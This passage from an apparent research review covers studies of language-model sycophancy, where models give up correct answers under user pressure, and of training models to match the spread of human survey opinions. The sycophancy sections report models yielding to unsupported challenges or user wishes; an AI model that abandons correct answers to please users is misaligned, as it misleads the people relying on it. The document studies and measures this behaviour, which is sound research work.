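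This result was extreme. On questions about lesser-known people and things, training the same model against pressure cut yielding by 41.9 points and raised updating by about 10. Across four models and four datasets, this training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases. At least one measure of updating got worse in nine of those 12, though some of the losses were small, such as 3.0 points. The four cases where yielding did not fall were all in Qwen3-8B, which rarely yielded to begin with.

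Training on both goals did better. For Llama-3.1-8B on true-or-false claims, it cut yielding by 26.4 points and slightly improved updating, so it kept most of the benefit without the loss in updating. It improved both behaviours in nine of the 16 cases. In the other seven, three of them in Qwen3-8B, at least one measure got worse. A balanced set of examples therefore helps, but doesn't reliably remove the trade-off.

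Ma and colleagues attribute the trade-off to shared internal components. On one dataset, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in yielding were also among the 50 most involved in updating. They identified both groups by comparing a conversation with a follow-up message to one without, so part of the overlap may reflect a response to any second message.

### Room to check a claim

Itai Shapira's team asked for only an option letter, so the models could not work through a claim in writing. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged models' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", varied how much they could write before answering again, and found that the amount can matter a great deal.

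When its replies were limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B gave up 8.4% of its right answers after a challenge and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it gave up 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. An internal signal learned only from wrong answers also helped predict which right answers the model would give up when replies were short, but it added nothing to the predictions from the model's confidence when replies were long. Some of the link between yielding and correction may thus come from cutting models off before they finish reasoning. Lee tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the challenge contained no evidence, so the result may not apply to challenges from trusted sources.

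Larger models also differ from smaller ones in whether they check their answers. In the arithmetic tests of *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated when pressured. When the user stated an opposing view, it gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually showed no calculation and gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones.

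Some methods make a model yield less to pressure without making it update less on information. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, have a model quote the passages in a prompt that apply pressure and those that give relevant information, then weaken the influence of the pressure on the answer and strengthen that of the information. With this method, Qwen3.5-9B followed pressure 6.0% of the time instead of 24.5%, and the supplied information 60.2% instead of 50.5%. A simpler method, which filters the prompt before the model answers, reduced the figures to 9.3% and 31.3%. The information in these tests was deliberately false, so the method could also make a model easier to mislead with a bad document.

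### How both accounts can be true

The evidence for the updating account comes from multiple-choice questions about facts. Praise for a poem or approval of someone's conduct often involves no factual claim that a model could accept as evidence. Removing the 1,000 weights did not consistently reduce either flattery or social sycophancy. In Qwen2.5-7B, the measure of overly positive feedback rose from 42% to 48%. Itai Shapira, Cheng and Orgad accept that these may be separate behaviours with different causes.

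Their appendix also reports results for user wishes such as "I'd be pleased if you said B", which give no information about whether B is correct. These wishes changed 58% of Llama's correct answers and 74% of Qwen's, at least as many as the beliefs and doubts used to select the weights (57% and 51%). Evidence alone can't account for these changes. The models may have treated the wishes as instructions, since one version was "Please let it be B".

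The preference account and the updating account are compatible because they explain different things. Itai Shapira and colleagues earlier traced sycophancy to the preferences a model is trained on, which help explain how much weight it learns to give a user's remark. The updating account describes how that remark affects an answer after training.

Suppose a model is choosing between its own answer and the user's, and its own leads by 2.5 in log-odds, which gives the user's answer a probability of 8%. Before preference-based fine-tuning, the user's remark adds 1 to the log-odds of that answer and raises its probability to 18%. If agreement earns a reward 0.5 higher and β is 0.25, the exact solution adds another 0.5/0.25 = 2, which raises the probability to 62%. The model was already using the remark as information, and training increased the remark's effect.

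If the reward favours agreement whether or not the user is right, it will boost correct and incorrect suggestions equally. A penalty on all agreement would then prevent some justified changes of mind along with the unjustified ones. It is less clear whether a reward for agreeing with users also gives more weight to textbooks and tools. Itai Shapira's team tested only tuned models, so their results can't settle this. A better test would compare the influence of users and trusted sources in the same model before and after preference-based fine-tuning. If approval is the main cause, the user's influence should grow more than that of the trusted sources.

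### Scoring a test in which the user is sometimes right

Three hypothetical models each have 200 conversations. In 100 of them, the model starts with the right answer and the user suggests a wrong one without evidence. In the other 100, the model starts with a wrong answer and the user gives the right one with a reason the model can check.

| Model | Gives up a right answer | Corrects a wrong answer | Difference | Accuracy after a challenge, from 80% |
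|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 5% | 5% | 0 | 77% |
| Discerning | 15% | 75% | 60 | 83% |
| Compliant | 80% | 80% | 0 | 32% |

A test in which the user is always wrong would rank the stubborn model first. He et al. instead subtract the rate of following pressure from the rate of updating, as shown in the fourth column. By that score, the discerning model is clearly best, and the stubborn model is no better than the compliant one.

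The last column uses a formula from Lee. If a is the model's initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it gives up, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

For the discerning model this is 0.2 × 0.75 − 0.8 × 0.15, a gain of 3 percentage points. Challenges raise its accuracy as long as it starts below c/(c + k), or 83%. If it started at 95%, its accuracy would fall to about 85%, while the stubborn model's would fall only to about 91%. The calculation assumes that users challenge right and wrong answers equally often. If they mostly object to real mistakes, the discerning model does better.

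A model that accepted any suggestion with a reason attached could still score well on this test. It could change 5% of its right answers and correct 95% of its wrong ones, for a difference of 90 percentage points. The test therefore also needs wrong suggestions with plausible but faulty reasons. In experiments by Itai Shapira's team, such suggestions changed 90% of Llama's correct answers, and still changed 55% with the 1,000 weights removed.

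## Attempts to combine usefulness with human variety, 2024 to 2026

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, defined three ways a model can respect people's differing views. Suppose someone asks whether it is wrong to eat meat. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out all the reasonable answers in one reply. (The "Overton window", in political science, is the range of views that the public finds acceptable.) A steerable model answers as a vegan or a cattle farmer would, if prompted to. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some chosen population does. If 80% of that population sees nothing wrong with eating meat, 80% of the model's replies take that view.

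Distributional pluralism therefore means adopting distributional faithfulness as a design goal. Researchers who simulate populations clearly need models with this property, but it is much less clear that an assistant should have it.

### Whether an assistant should answer like the public

The case for matching a population is strongest in simulation, such as when researchers test a survey on a model before paying for respondents. Sorensen and colleagues also argue for it on grounds of fairness. RLHF fits one reward to all raters and so treats their disagreements as noise. A view that 20% of people hold may then appear in almost none of the model's answers, and since millions of people consult the same few models, they all get the same slant.

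Another argument for varied answers is that they express uncertainty honestly, but this holds only for questions that no fact settles, because the popularity of a belief doesn't show whether it is true. A user who asks once also sees only one of the possible answers. If opinion splits 80 to 20, a reply that gives the split is more useful to someone who wants to know it.

The case against matching the range of human answers is that people are often wrong, biased or unkind, and a user normally wants a good answer rather than a random person's. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributionally pluralistic model would express harmful views in proportion to how common they are. If 5% of people would answer a request for help with an insult, the model would insult one in 20 users who asked for help. Developers could exclude unreasonable answers and rescale the probabilities of the rest,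 but they would have to decide what is unreasonable, and the model would no longer match the population.

It is also unclear which population a general assistant should match. Sorensen and colleagues compared sets of survey answers using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Japanese and American answers were 0.26 apart, so a model that matched one country perfectly would be 0.26 from the other. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was further from the American answers than the Japanese answers were, at 0.37 before tuning and 0.53 afterwards.

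Overton pluralism suits an assistant better. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that this form of pluralism is compatible with current tuning methods, because long replies usually include a few perspectives. Sorensen and colleagues are less confident, since raters tend to like assertive answers. They also warn that a badly chosen range of views creates false balance.

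They also note that one model may be unable to satisfy both goals. This is true for a single prompt, because a survey respondent picks one option, while an Overton-pluralistic reply covers them all. But a model could give a balanced reply to a user who asks about eating meat and an 80-20 forecast to a researcher who asks what the public thinks of it.

### Training on survey shares

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues knew of no tuning method designed to match a population's answers. They suggested training on survey data but were unsure how well the trained model would handle new questions. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, using 3,229 questions from Pew Research polls of Americans. For each question, they had the distribution of answers within each of 22 groups, such as Southerners, Republicans and people without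 a high school diploma.

The prompt names a group and asks the question, and the model gives a probability to each option's letter. Training minimises the average over questions q and groups g of

KL(p_H(·|q,g) ‖ p_θ(·|q,g))

where p_H contains the real shares and p_θ the model's probabilities. In effect, this is the pre-training objective with the group's shares as the target.

On about 500 contentious Pew questions that were not in the training data, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.173 from people's answers before this training. Training on the full shares reduced the distance to 0.106, but training on just each group's most popular answer reduced it only to 0.163.

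Across four base models, the training cut the distance on these questions by 32% to 40% compared with the best prompt. It also worked on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs, and on groups absent from the training data. For Llama 2, it closed about 43% of the gap between the prompted model's error and the error from resampling real respondents when the groups were new, and 47% when they were in the training data. Before training, naming a level of education in the prompt did not bring the model's answers closer to those of that group. Afterwards, its predictions differed by level of education much as real answers did.

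Suh and colleagues also started from the chat version of the same Llama model, which had gone through RLHF. The table gives the Wasserstein distances, where lower is better.

| Starting model | Pew, prompted | Pew, after survey training | General Social Survey, prompted | General Social Survey, after survey training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Chat | 0.308 | 0.109 | 0.383 | 0.148 |

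A uniform guess scores 0.178 on the Pew questions and 0.208 on the others. The chat model did much worse at first because it put most of its probability on one letter, often A. Survey training almost eliminated its disadvantage on the Pew questions, but it remained clear on the other survey. This suggests that RLHF had hidden most of the relevant knowledge without destroying it, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

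The best of these models still had a distance of 0.094 on the Pew questions, compared with 0.031 from resampling real respondents. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would bring one of the smaller models to about 0.07. They evaluated only survey predictions, so their results do not show whether the retrained chat model was still a helpful assistant.

### Correcting too little and too much variety

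The September 2026 study by Skobelev and colleagues used individual answers for training instead of group shares. The prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, and the model learned to predict the option chosen by one respondent who fit that description. Over many respondents, this training also pushes the model's predicted probabilities towards the real shares. The data came from the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey, with up to 4.7 million answers from a single survey.

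As a formula, their measure of variety, the probability that two answers match, is

C(p) = Σ p(a)²

For a 60-30-10 split, C is 0.46. About 3,000 training examples were enough to keep the typical ratio of the model's C to the human C within 10% of 1 for all four instruction-tuned models on every survey. With fewer examples, the ratio could move further from 1. One Qwen model's ratio on the General Social Survey started at 0.99, rose to 2.22 early in training, and then returned to 0.99.

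Answers can have the right amount of variety but the wrong opinions, since a 10-30-60 split also has a C of 0.46. Skobelev and colleagues therefore checked the total variation distance too. Its median fell from 0.32–0.76, depending on the model and survey, to 0.06–0.11. For respondents whose answers were not used in training or to monitor it, the final figures were 0.19–0.28, though some of those comparisons rest on as few as five human answers. Training and testing used the same questions, so this study, unlike Suh's, provides no evidence about new questions.

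The theory behind the study explains why closer imitation must eventually correct variety in either direction. For human answers p and model answers q,

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

As the KL divergence goes to zero, the model's answers cannot be much narrower or much more varied than people's. Preference-based fine-tuning does not guarantee this, because its target π* can differ from the human distribution. If people's answers split 60-40 and the target is 98-2, C is 0.52 for people and 0.96 for the target. More data brings the model closer to the target but does not reduce the 0.44 difference between the target and people.

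To test models that started with too much variety, the researchers compared the structure of the models' Python solutions to programming problems with that of human solutions. Two Qwen models varied too much, and fine-tuning on human programs raised their ratios from 0.74 to 0.92 and from 0.84 to 1.00. The ratio for a Gemma model that varied too little fell from 1.64 to 0.97. These figures count only programs with valid syntax. The share of valid programs rose sharply in both Qwen models, in one case from 13.5% to 89.7%, but fell by 3.5 and 7.5 percentage points in the two Gemma models. The researchers did not compare what the programs did when run, so the results are little evidence of how useful the programs were.

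### Centaur and its critics

Centaur was trained on what people did in experiments rather than what they said about themselves in surveys. To create it, Binz, Akata and colleagues, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), assembled Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. They wrote out each participant's session as text and trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on it. The loss counted only the words that recorded a participant's response, so the model learned to predict those responses and not the experimenters' instructions.

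On participants left out of training, the average negative log-likelihood fell from 0.58 to 0.44, which means the typical probability the model gave to a person's actual response rose from 56% to 64%. Centaur outperformed specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. Its negative log-likelihood also fell on a familiar task with a new cover story (0.63 to 0.51), a choice among three slot machines when the most similar training tasks had two (0.62 to 0.42), and logical reasoning, which the training data had excluded (1.92 to 1.65).

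Binz and colleagues came closest to measuring usefulness after fine-tuning. Centaur's scores on standard machine-learning benchmarks stayed stable, and some improved. But these benchmarks test ability at set tasks, and Centaur began as a base model, so it had no assistant training to lose.

Critics doubt that Centaur understands the experiments. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* describes a January 2026 paper that argues the model learned statistical shortcuts from its training data. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*, the critics removed the task instructions in one test and, in another, also removed the description of the procedure, leaving only the choice symbols. A model that still predicts better than chance without the information it needs for the task must be relying on patterns in the answers. The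 preprint *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises the same suspicion.

Such patterns can reflect real habits, like repeating the last choice, and Centaur did predict the behavior of participants who were not in its training data. The objection is more serious for a researcher who wants to know how people would respond to a new instruction. A model that ignored instructions could not predict that, but it might still pass the test with a new cover story, because people's choices would follow much the same pattern under either story.

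Other critics dispute what Centaur contributes to psychology. *Centaur: A model without a theory* praises the dataset but questions whether the model helps build a theory of cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also raises theoretical concerns. Science (2025) reported complaints that Centaur could recall too many digits and respond with superhuman speed. The theoretical objections matter little for simulation, because a model can predict well without explaining anything. The complaint about memory matters more, because simulated participants who hardly forget anything don't represent real ones well.

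### A separate model for simulation

All three projects produced specialised predictors, so the evidence for faithfulness is strongest when developers keep simulation separate from assistance. This separation also avoids the dispute about the goal, because nobody asks the simulator for advice. The simulator need not be a second full-sized model. Binz and colleagues left Llama's parameters unchanged and trained a small add-on, called a low-rank adapter, with 0.15% as many parameters. Training took about five days on one graphics processor. In principle, a company could run one base model and attach a different adapter for each job.

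The main difficulty is getting human data that covers the right population and stays up to date. Because the leading base models are closed, outside researchers also have to start from weaker ones. Specialised training does not improve everything, either. *AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on interviews and surveys. The trained models predicted individuals' attitudes correctly 55% to 57% of the time, compared with at most 45% for prompted general models. But they were no better at predicting the distribution of attitudes in a group than the same models given a few examples in the prompt instead. For the Qwen model, the Wasserstein distance, where lower is better, was 0.385 after training and 0.372 with examples. Graders found two of the models more natural in their interview answers after training, and the third less natural.

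### One model with two instructions

The simplest approach is to keep the same assistant and change the request. Two ways to do this are verbalised sampling and asking the model what share of people would choose each answer. Large tuned models already estimate these shares fairly accurately, and the assistant keeps all its usual abilities.

Instructions work less well when a researcher needs separate simulated people. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning on a South Korean survey about true and false COVID-19 claims. They gave every method that used human answers data from the same 74 respondents and tested it on the other 1,392. The table shows how well each method predicted people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. The correlation compares predicted and actual ability person by person, and the distance compares their overall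 distributions.

| Method | Correlation (higher is better) | Distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, all claims at once | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Prompt, one claim at a time | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Prompt with five respondents' answers, all claims at once | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Fine-tuned, answers as text | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuned, answers from an added classifier | 0.37 | 0.17 |

Fine-tuning gave the best results only with an added output layer that picks one of five fixed categories. When the fine-tuned model wrote its answers as text, it did worse than the better prompts. With so few respondents, a careful prompt can compete with training, although results depend heavily on how the model is asked. The arrangement also depends on the model following the switch. In the repeated games, base models kept their advantage over tuned models even when the tuned models were prompted to predict what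 a participant had done.

### One training objective for both

A single objective would have to reward both good advice and human variety, but the existing proposals mostly have other targets. Preference matching targets the split among raters, and MARA targets equal shares for all good answers. Neither target is the share of people who would give each answer themselves. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses RLHF to teach a single small model to present several perspectives. That could make a better assistant, but a reply that lists five views doesn't show how many people hold each.

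Modular Pluralism, an earlier method, combines a main model with others trained on text from different communities. In Suh and colleagues' tests on the Pew questions, it picked the wrong option as a group's most popular answer 55.6% of the time, down from 72.7% with ordinary prompting. But its predictions of how a group's answers were divided among the options were much further from the real division than a uniform guess, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.285.

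Sorensen and colleagues suggest modelling each rater separately, as a member of a jury, and combining the n members' scores j₁ to jₙ for an answer into one reward:

w = [(1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

With α = 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. A larger α gives more weight to the least satisfied members, and at α = 1 the formula becomes the geometric mean. Suppose seven of ten members give answer A a score of 0.9 and the other three give it 0.1, while all ten give answer B 0.6. The ordinary average is higher for A (0.66 against 0.60), but the geometric mean is higher for B (0.60 against 0.47). Giving more weight to the least satisfied protects a minority from answers it strongly dislikes, but it does not preserve variety, because training still maximises a single reward.

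A more direct approach would add Suh's survey loss to an assistant's usual loss:

total loss = assistant loss + λ × average KL(p_H ‖ p_θ)

where λ sets the weight of the survey questions. The two parts apply to different prompts, so a flexible enough model could in theory do well on both. OpenAI mixed text prediction into InstructGPT's RLHF in a similar way. Suh, Skobelev and their colleagues did not train a model this way. A fair test would compare it with a separate assistant and a separate simulator, using users' ratings of its advice as well as its predictions for surveys it had not seen.
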